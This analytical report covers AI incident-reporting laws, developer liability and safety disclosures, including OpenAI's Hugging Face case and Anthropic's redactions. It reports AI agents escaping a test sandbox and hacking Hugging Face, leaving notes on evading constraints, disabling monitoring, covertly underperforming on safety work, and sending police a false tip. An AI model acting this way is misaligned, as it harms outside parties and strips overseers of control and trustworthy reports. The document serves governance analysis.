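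Someone injured by a model could sue for negligence and request the developer's incident report in discovery. Legal privilege would probably not protect the report, because the developer must write it whether or not anyone sues. Capital One lost its privilege claim for the same reason. The New York and Illinois laws state that they create no right for private individuals to sue over a violation. This protects a developer from a claim that it reported late, but not from a claim over the injury itself.

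The contents of the report could also help a plaintiff. The developer has to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. For the second category, it must state that a *foreseeable* and material risk came about and that its model materially contributed to the harm. Foreseeability and causation are two of the main things a plaintiff must prove in a negligence case. A careful lawyer would want the report to say that the developer is filing as a precaution and admits nothing. New York's law expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible, which may protect it a little.

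California also lets developers write very little. It requires only a short statement, and developers can run the detailed investigation behind it through lawyers, as after a data breach. The Code of Practice calls for much more, including an analysis of the incident's root cause and any failures of the developer's safeguards, and data on near misses that seem connected with the incident. This information would be far more useful both to other developers and to anyone suing the company.

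The AI Act's confidentiality rules don't prevent the Commission from using a report to enforce the Act against the company that sent it. EU aviation law gives more protection to people who report accidental violations. A new product liability directive may also make lawsuits easier in Europe. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software, and lets a court order a company to disclose evidence once an injured person has made a plausible case.

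### Does it help not to know?

A developer's duty to report depends on what it knows. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that suspects a problem could delay the deadline by investigating slowly. This is harder in New York and Illinois, where the deadline starts when the developer learns the relevant facts, even if it hasn't yet concluded that an incident occurred. But facts in logs that the company never reads don't start the deadline.

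Other parts of the laws make ignorance riskier. All three states require large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they assess catastrophic risks and identify incidents. A company that promises to monitor its models for deception can be fined if it doesn't, though it could protect itself by promising less. New York requires the framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail", while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them, so a vague framework is safer there.

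The quarterly summary requirement has a similar gap. A large developer must send Cal OES a summary of *any* assessment of the risk from internal use. If it makes no assessment during a quarter, it has nothing to summarize, though it may have committed to making one in its own framework.

The AI Act gives developers less room to avoid looking for problems. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate their models, test them adversarially, and track and document serious incidents. A developer still chooses most of the tests, and it may never learn what happened in a product that another firm built on its model. But failing to test models or track incidents violates the Act and carries the same maximum fine as failing to report an incident.

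### Silence that the law allows

A developer may say nothing about an incident because the law doesn't require a report. If an intruder copies a frontier model's weights and nobody gets hurt, none of the three state laws requires one, but a European developer that signed the Code would have five days to report the same theft. A company that reports the theft to EU authorities but not to California is following both sets of rules, so its silence in California is not evidence that it fears liability.

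The best-known example is OpenAI's July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face. State officials said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A higher fine would not have made the incident reportable.

Fear of liability can explain a company's decision not to report an event only if the event met, or might have met, the legal definition of a reportable incident. In doubtful cases, especially those involving deception, it is hard to tell whether the company feared liability or believed the event fell outside the definition, because a lawyer who fears a lawsuit has a reason to read the definition narrowly. It would help to know whether the same lawyer reads it as narrowly when there is no risk of a lawsuit.

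The legislature seems to have considered a slightly wider threshold. SB 53's whistleblower section has a second definition of a critical safety incident, which includes the theft of weights if it damages property, even if nobody is injured. That definition helps determine which employees the section protects, but doesn't affect what the company must report.

### California's plans after the first year

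In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom cited apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI and cases in which AI agents had worked to defeat companies' security measures. He assembled a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, and told agencies to speed up work on two new laws on independent safety reviewers and AI auditors.

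The recommendations came out two months later. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and baseline safety standards set by the state. The state could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. None of this is law yet, and the announcement doesn't specify which further incidents developers would have to report. It mentions "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If that account is accurate and few of the incidents injured anyone, most probably fell below the current reporting threshold.

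SB 53's review process would not fix this. By January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," but this requirement doesn't cover the definition of "critical safety incident."

The most detailed outside study of California's SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. It describes the law as a way to collect evidence about AI risks before the state decides on stricter rules. Companies can design their own safety practices but must disclose enough for the government to check their claims. Singer and colleagues say California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They count how the state sorts incoming reports among the early choices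 that will shape how it manages risk for years. They expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve.

One of the study's authors has since joined Cal OES, which receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which has to file them. An adviser to the project now works for OpenAI. All three finished their work on the study before they moved. The study mainly advises on how to carry out the law. It argues that the state needs more information, but a narrow reporting threshold would explain that need at least as well as fear of liability would.

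California has not yet published the number of AI incident reports it has received. Developers and members of the public can file reports through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which gives no total. Cal OES must publish anonymized, combined information from the reports every year, beginning on 1 January 2027. New York and Illinois will begin publishing theirs in 2028 and 2029, respectively.

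Even a total of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that no incidents qualified, that developers didn't notice those that did, or that they noticed but didn't report them. As with data breaches, distinguishing these explanations would require a separate list of known incidents to compare with the reports. The EU may offer a better test, because its duty to report began a year before the Commission could impose fines. If developers filed many more reports for similar kinds of incident after fines became possible in August 2026, the threat of a fine probably made a difference. The AI Office would have to allow for the publicity around the Hugging Face incident, which came weeks earlier.

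## The Hugging Face incident: a disclosure followed by a lawsuit

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the incident publicly, although probably no American state law required it to report the incident to anyone. Less than four months later, California sued OpenAI. OpenAI could hardly have kept this incident secret, which is the main reason another developer's lawyer would be only partly right to conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

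### What happened in July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that, to get a true measurement, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. It had confined them to a "sandbox", an isolated environment meant to have no route to the open internet. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. Their instructions were to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

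The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of AI agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI didn't notice it at the time. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and told the FBI. OpenAI only later connected the attack with its own test.

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. On 21 July OpenAI said its models were responsible. A day earlier it had disclosed a separate incident, in which another unreleased model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub.

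### The investigations

On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They said OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, and told it to preserve documents on eleven subjects, including any internal investigation of the incident and any recommendation for stronger safeguards in testing. Lawyers often advise companies not to create such documents after a data breach.

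The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop testing its models' advanced hacking abilities until it could show that the testing was safe. A halt would have reduced the risk of another escape, but OpenAI would have learned less about what its models could do. A developer that preferred not to find dangerous abilities could now cite the letter as a respectable reason not to look.

Several of the letter's demands quote OpenAI's announcement word for word. Alabama went further. On 24 August, its attorney general made public a subpoena demanding that OpenAI respond to an investigation of its safeguards (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The subpoena defined the incident as everything described in OpenAI's post or in Hugging Face's technical timeline, plus related events, so anything the two companies explained there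 was plainly covered.

But some of the most damaging details in the August letter came from Reuters, not from OpenAI. These included that an agent had left notes explaining how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints, and that tests produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. OpenAI would have faced questions about both even if its own announcement had been very brief.

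California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation by early September, according to a Politico report summarized in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta already had a reason to watch OpenAI because he had cleared the company's restructuring a year earlier, under a binding agreement that included security commitments.

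Later that month a German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as 13 May. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report, says that neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence linking this activity to the July attack. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May event in its August incident report, but the researchers thought the activity went beyond what the report described.

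A public-interest law nonprofit filed the first lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack in late September, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and revealed the subpoena the next day, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. On 12 November four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, and on 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI on behalf of the state.

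### Did OpenAI have to report the incident?

Three of the four categories of critical safety incident in California's SB 53 require injury, death or catastrophic harm. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so the main question is whether the attack fell into the fourth, a model deceiving its developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined this category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, within days of OpenAI's announcement, and found each part of it uncertain.

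The model must first have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's models got past its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but getting past restrictions doesn't necessarily involve deception. Arnold and Llerena point out that the models may have just used every means available to finish the task, and that public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI might be able to tell from its logs. If a model had altered a record of its activity, for example, that would be much better evidence of deception than the escape alone.

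The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED read the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought this requirement was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the law's wording better, since a hacking test isn't designed to elicit deception.

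Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest element to satisfy. The attack showed that models could break into a company without human direction, and an unsupervised cyberattack is one kind of conduct the law associates with catastrophe. But the financial damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. If greater hacking ability were enough, almost every improved model would meet this requirement.

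An incident counts only if it meets all of these conditions, so doubt about each one lowers the chance that it counts. Suppose a lawyer sees a 60 per cent chance that a court would find deception, a 70 per cent chance that it would find that the evaluation exclusion did not apply, and a 30 per cent chance that it would find the increase in risk. If the three questions are independent, the chance that OpenAI had to report the incident is about 13 per cent. Even if the state were certain to discover a failure to report and impose the maximum fine of $1 million, the expected penalty would be only about $126,000.

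Arnold and Llerena don't pursue another possible basis for a reporting duty. The Hugging Face attack might qualify under the looser reading of SB 53's second category, which doesn't require losses on a catastrophic scale. Pho reported on 9 September that state officials said the hack fell below the reporting threshold, so they evidently didn't read the law that way. But OpenAI would have had to decide whether to report by early August, so it couldn't have relied on the officials' reading unless they had shared it privately.

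OpenAI's legal duty to report the incident was therefore doubtful at best. Even a report under SB 53 could have been brief and would have stayed out of public records. OpenAI went well beyond this by announcing the incident publicly.

A later discovery fits the fourth category better. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The monitoring was OpenAI's own, and the agents were apparently in ordinary use rather than in a test. A company lawyer would still have to judge whether the discovery demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

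### What California alleges

Bonta's lawsuit makes two claims, neither of them under SB 53, so the state can win without showing that OpenAI failed to file a report. The first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public when it gave assurances that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. The second is public nuisance, a traditional claim against someone who endangers the community at large. Here the alleged danger is to anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

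Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take away any profits from the alleged practices. According to *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026), the state also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each person misled by a safety promise, one million people would mean $2.5 billion per defendant.

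Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Bonta cites the October report on disabled monitoring, and a research report from about a month later which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The complaint uses these findings as evidence that OpenAI's assurances were false. Bonta also notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) describes a further argument, that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring required by its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

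OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but Rijo reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, by the state's count. Bonta describes only some of the 80 losses of control as attacks on outsiders, so the gap does not mean that OpenAI concealed more than 50 hacks. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes a public statement by the attorney general that blurred this difference by calling the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents".

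The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has tested these allegations. The state sued 47 days after the September subpoena, and companies often spend longer than that negotiating what they must hand over.

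OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since July, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general, and would keep doing so. If other laboratories have the same problem, the suit may be unfair to OpenAI, but OpenAI's earlier assurances could still have been false.

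### Did OpenAI suffer for being open?

Arnold and Llerena predicted in July that as long as reporting stayed mostly voluntary, companies that offered information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Much of what followed fits that prediction. At the time, according to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a model escaping containment. Investigators then used OpenAI's posts to decide what to ask for, and California used the company's research as evidence.

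The July announcement is nevertheless a poor example of openness that backfired. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and told the FBI, so OpenAI could only choose whether to identify itself before someone else did. Suppose disclosing an incident adds $10 million to a developer's expected legal costs, while being caught after keeping quiet would cost $50 million. Keeping quiet is then cheaper only if the chance of being caught is below 20 per cent. OpenAI's chance was surely much higher, because the FBI already knew about the attack.

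The October findings are a better example, since no outside victim had forced OpenAI to publish them. They appeared in a lawsuit about six weeks later. It would be understandable if OpenAI's lawyers now wanted to review research on how its models evade monitoring before it is published. Meta's lawyers allegedly began screening sensitive research for similar reasons after the 2021 leak.

Even so, California is suing over how OpenAI tested its models and what it promised about safety, not over its decision to disclose the incident. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state started investigating after the attack. Anthropic had also disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model got out of an isolated system in April, after a researcher challenged it to, and then found its own way to the wider internet. But the August letter, Alabama's subpoena and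 California's lawsuit all concerned OpenAI, whose models had broken into Hugging Face. Since both companies disclosed, the harm to Hugging Face explains this difference better than disclosure does, though two companies are too few to be sure.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofits' lawsuit of 12 November, also names Google and Meta as defendants, although neither had disclosed an escape by the time of KQED's article in July. It seeks court orders rather than money, so it's a smaller threat than California's lawsuit. Developers can also be sued for staying silent. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT.

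Lawsuits like California's could discourage disclosure of future incidents if they make it more expensive relative to concealment. If they raise the cost of disclosing in the earlier example from $10 million to $20 million and change nothing else, silence becomes cheaper whenever the chance of being caught is below 40 per cent. The developer would then hide incidents with a 20 to 40 per cent chance of discovery, which it would previously have disclosed. But if the cost of being caught also doubles, to $100 million, the threshold stays at 20 per cent. Bonta accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency as well as unsafe testing, which should raise the cost of concealment. Whether that cost rises enough to offset a higher cost of disclosure depends on how the court treats what OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld.

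OpenAI doesn't appear to have been frightened into silence before the lawsuit. Soon after receiving the letter from the attorneys general, its staff told a security conference in Las Vegas that the models had worked together through message boards. OpenAI then published its August incident report, and it kept publishing findings in October and November while under investigation.

In late August OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against in 2025. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the state to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing. The request is weaker evidence than the publications because OpenAI could have had other motives for it. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, said that smaller competitors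 might not be able to absorb the costs. A company that thought it was suffering for its openness would also have reason to want its rivals to face the same demands, so the request is compatible with some fear of liability.

### What a chilling effect would look like

A drop in the number of incidents OpenAI discloses would not be enough to show a chilling effect. The company says it has strengthened its safeguards, which should reduce the number of incidents if they work. Researchers would also need to know what the company found and chose not to disclose.

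Incidents discovered by outsiders offer one way to check whether fear of lawsuits is reducing disclosure. OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after other people reported them, but it may not have known about them earlier. In the case of RubyGems, a repository of software packages, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of their models' role only after an AI safety group, the Nightingale Collective, found it. If so, the company wasn't withholding that information before then. It would therefore help to establish from internal records whether the developer already knew about each incident that outsiders discovered. If the share of incidents that developers knew about but hadn't disclosed rose after November, and rose most where no victim was likely to notice, fear of lawsuits would be a good explanation.

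OpenAI's reports may become less detailed before they become less frequent. The company could keep publishing general research on how models misbehave but stop disclosing dates, targets and the warning signs it missed. It could also run its investigations through lawyers, or quietly give up the hacking tests that the attorneys general asked it to stop. Among other developers, the clearest sign that fear of liability was reducing disclosure would be a company that prepared to announce an escape and then decided not to on legal advice. Outsiders would probably learn of that only from an employee or through discovery in one of the lawsuits.

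So far, the possible signs that fear of liability reduced what OpenAI reported are the gap between the 80 incidents it counted and the 27 it published, and the redactions in its answers to the subpoenas. The gap has other plausible explanations, since OpenAI was still reviewing its records and may have considered some events too minor to publish. It also gave the total to the attorney general, which it probably wouldn't have done if it wanted to hide the scale of the problem. The redactions are consistent with fear of liability, but almost any company under investigation limits what it hands over, regardless of what it tells the public voluntarily.

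California sued less than three weeks ago, so it is too early to see how OpenAI's publications have changed. The other developers are even harder to judge. The nonprofits cite reports that several companies were investigating first dozens, then hundreds and then thousands of cyberattacks and similar losses of control. If those reports are right, the public knows about only a small fraction of the incidents. Two known cases involve Anthropic's models, which submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The nonprofits cite news stories for both, so it is unclear whether Anthropic volunteered the information or confirmed it after someone else had noticed.

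## What AI developers publish now that their safety statements can be enforced

Besides announcing incidents, large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which explain what they will do if a model becomes dangerous, and system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a particular model. Until recently both were voluntary, and a company that broke a promise in one risked little more than embarrassment. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has made large developers' frameworks binding and banned misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI also relies partly on the company's own safety assurances. Lawyers therefore now have more reason to delete promises or make them vaguer.

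The changes are easiest to follow at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2026 it dropped its firmest safety promise and kept important evidence out of an outside assessment, but it also began to publish regular reports on its risks and let outsiders criticize them. Competition explains the dropped promise and the missing evidence at least as well as fear of penalties does.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

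Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated a commitment from 2023 not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm until the company had safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the commitment to pause if safeguards weren't ready, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical newsletter essay. Anthropic replaced that commitment with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls ambitious but nonbinding, and regular Risk Reports, which outside experts review in some cases.

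The timing fits fear of enforcement, since SB 53 had taken effect less than eight weeks earlier and a company can't violate a commitment it has dropped. But the possible fine was tiny compared with what Anthropic might lose by pausing and falling behind competitors. Revenue figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) imply about $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026, so SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million equalled less than half an hour's revenue. Version 3.0 has an appendix on commitments related to competitors and a section of recommendations for the whole industry, which suggests that Anthropic was worried about stopping while others carried on.

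The policy had also started to loosen before any of these laws existed. In October 2024, almost a year before SB 53 became law, version 2.0 replaced some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones. SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, responded within a week by cutting Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, which moved it from "moderate" to "weak". SaferAI cut the score again, to 1.7, in October 2025. Legal risk may have contributed to the change in 2026, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much.

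A less noticeable change, to the documents Anthropic lists under risk assessment, could matter more to lawyers. In August 2025, Anthropic's summary of its voluntary commitments listed only the scaling policy there (Anthropic, 2025). By July 2026, it had added a Frontier Compliance Framework (Anthropic, 2026). With two documents, a company can keep its ambitions in one and limit the other to what it is sure it can do. Anthropic may also just have found it convenient to separate its legal duties from a policy it revises often. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, four revisions after February's version.

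Some of the nonbinding goals are quite precise. In February Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by January 2027, a method for finding flaws in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants combined in its "bug bounty", a programme that pays outsiders for finding such flaws. Anthropic reached the goal in October, nearly three months early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows the original wording beside the outcome, so readers can compare the two, although Anthropic judged the result itself.

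Outside scrutiny increased too. According to the policy's change log, in April Anthropic authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that will elect most of the company's board, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. A company that only wanted to reduce its legal exposure would have had little reason to do this.

### How little developers had disclosed about incidents

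For other developers, a useful starting point is a late-2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Its researchers looked for public evidence of how eight developers reported incidents and sent the companies a survey. The comparison lists their findings without scoring them.

The researchers found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the survey that it had incident response plans with thresholds for escalation, but a plan for handling incidents internally doesn't commit a company to disclosing them. For the three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud), the researchers cited national rules that require providers to report unlawful content to the authorities, but those rules are not mainly about dangerous model behavior.

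Neither California nor the EU could yet fine a developer for failing to report an incident, so fear of such fines can't explain this silence.

AI developers' promises to governments were already vague in places. Anthropic wrote that it "will notify" a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the company's second safety level. Google wrote that it would "aim to share relevant information" with authorities, but only if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety and sharing would help. Google carried that commitment over from the previous version of its framework. The institute found no comparable commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

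A few months later, after SB 53 had taken effect, four of these companies shared more with an outsider than the index might have led readers to expect. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape control. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. The companies volunteered, and xAI was not among them, so the pilot doesn't show how the whole industry reacted to the law. But it is evidence against the idea that enforceable statements made these four stop talking to evaluators.

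A separate index, in Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), assesses governments rather than companies. It covers 24 countries and 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In most of the others, a developer might not report an incident simply because no office was ready to receive the report.

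### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

In the autumn of 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

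Readers can see that estimate, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential material that might help its competitors speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions removed the analysis of bottlenecks that could slow further progress. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the report at all.

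Anthropic's stated reason combines a safety motive with a commercial one, and either would lead to the same redactions. Any company has a commercial reason not to help its competitors speed up, and one that considers rapid AI progress dangerous also has a safety reason.

Fear of lawsuits would produce a different pattern, because someone suing Anthropic would probably learn more from a frank account of models that misbehave than from data on how fast its researchers work. METR had reviewed such an account a few weeks earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but didn't change its conclusions. This contrast favours trade secrecy over fear of litigation as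 the explanation. However, the October review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal Risk Report, so it probably contained fewer secrets than the other project, which weakens the evidence.

Anthropic was redacting documents before SB 53 took effect. METR had received both redacted and unredacted drafts of the company's report on sabotage by AI models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). SB 53 was enacted about a month before that review came out, so it could conceivably have influenced the redactions.

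The number of redactions in a report is a poor measure of its openness. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had no redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its argument. Among other problems, the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. In the autumn assessment, by contrast, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers of that assessment know much more about what is missing.

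### The sentence missing from the August report

The August 2026 Risk Report is a better example of guarded wording. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up there was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

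The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered most to anyone asking whether the company had reached its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

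Trade secrecy explains this omission less well than it explains the redactions in METR's assessment. Admitting that the speed-up might be more than twofold would not reveal any technique, though it would tell competitors something about Anthropic's pace. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid questions about the extra safety measures that come with the threshold, or an editor may have simplified a complicated paragraph. Fear of a legal claim over a misleading statement would have been a reason to include the doubt. The published documents don't show which explanation is right.

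### Security, reputation and speed

Withholding some safety information protects the public. If a developer finds a way around its safeguards against biological weapons, publishing the details could help someone make such a weapon. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to share such information privately. Their agreement covers flaws that could compromise safety, unauthorized access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. If the agreement works, a developer can warn the other members without making the information public. The Future of Life Institute found few details of how the companies were using it.

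Reputation affects which bad news companies publish. The institute listed eight reports on malicious use of OpenAI's systems between February 2024 and October 2025. These reports make OpenAI look vigilant because they describe it stopping propagandists or hackers, whereas a report that its own model escaped a test makes it look careless. Embarrassing failures also attract lawsuits, so the difference in coverage doesn't show how much is due to concern for reputation and how much to fear of liability.

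Developers also work faster than they can report. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report described the situation on 15 July, a delay that would have seemed fine a year earlier but now felt long. Reviewers have the same problem. METR published its critical review of the February report in May, by which time a developer may have a stronger model.

Sometimes safety information is missing because nobody has it, rather than because the developer is hiding it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, couldn't properly check the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This is a serious gap in the evidence, and Transformer complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

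Developers still publish findings that reflect badly on them. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, from November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Anthropic's August report described an unreleased system, "Model 2", that scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8 per cent for the best earlier model. Mowshowitz thought Model 2 might be too dangerous to release, or just too specialized. Its inclusion in the report suggests that Anthropic was not trying to say as little as possible.

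### Selling shares

Investors became another group of readers for Anthropic's safety statements when the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in such an offering can sue the company if its registration statement was materially false or was misleading because it left out a fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

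Investors' claims can far exceed the fines in AI law. Suppose a company sells $50 billion of shares, which lose a fifth of their value when investors learn of a danger that the filing omitted. Buyers could claim up to $10 billion, or 10,000 times SB 53's maximum fine. The State of AI argues that discussing existential risk used to do Anthropic little harm because warnings helped its image as the careful laboratory, whereas a warning in a prospectus is a legal statement to investors.

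A company that can be sued for leaving something out has good reason to list every danger it can think of. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's section on risk factors runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they share its aims "may decline as a result". It added that insurers might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophe.

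Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played down the danger. By this account, Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated misaligned models mostly as an ordinary business problem, because it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Both descriptions can be right, since a frank sentence is easy to miss among 69,800 words and a company that wants to sell shares would rather not dwell on extinction. Liability for false statements also encourages companies to write "may" and "could", because hedged claims are hard to disprove.

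Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else. This is to be expected, because the law that governs such filings protects investors. If a model injures strangers, a prospectus mainly covers what the injury could cost the company.

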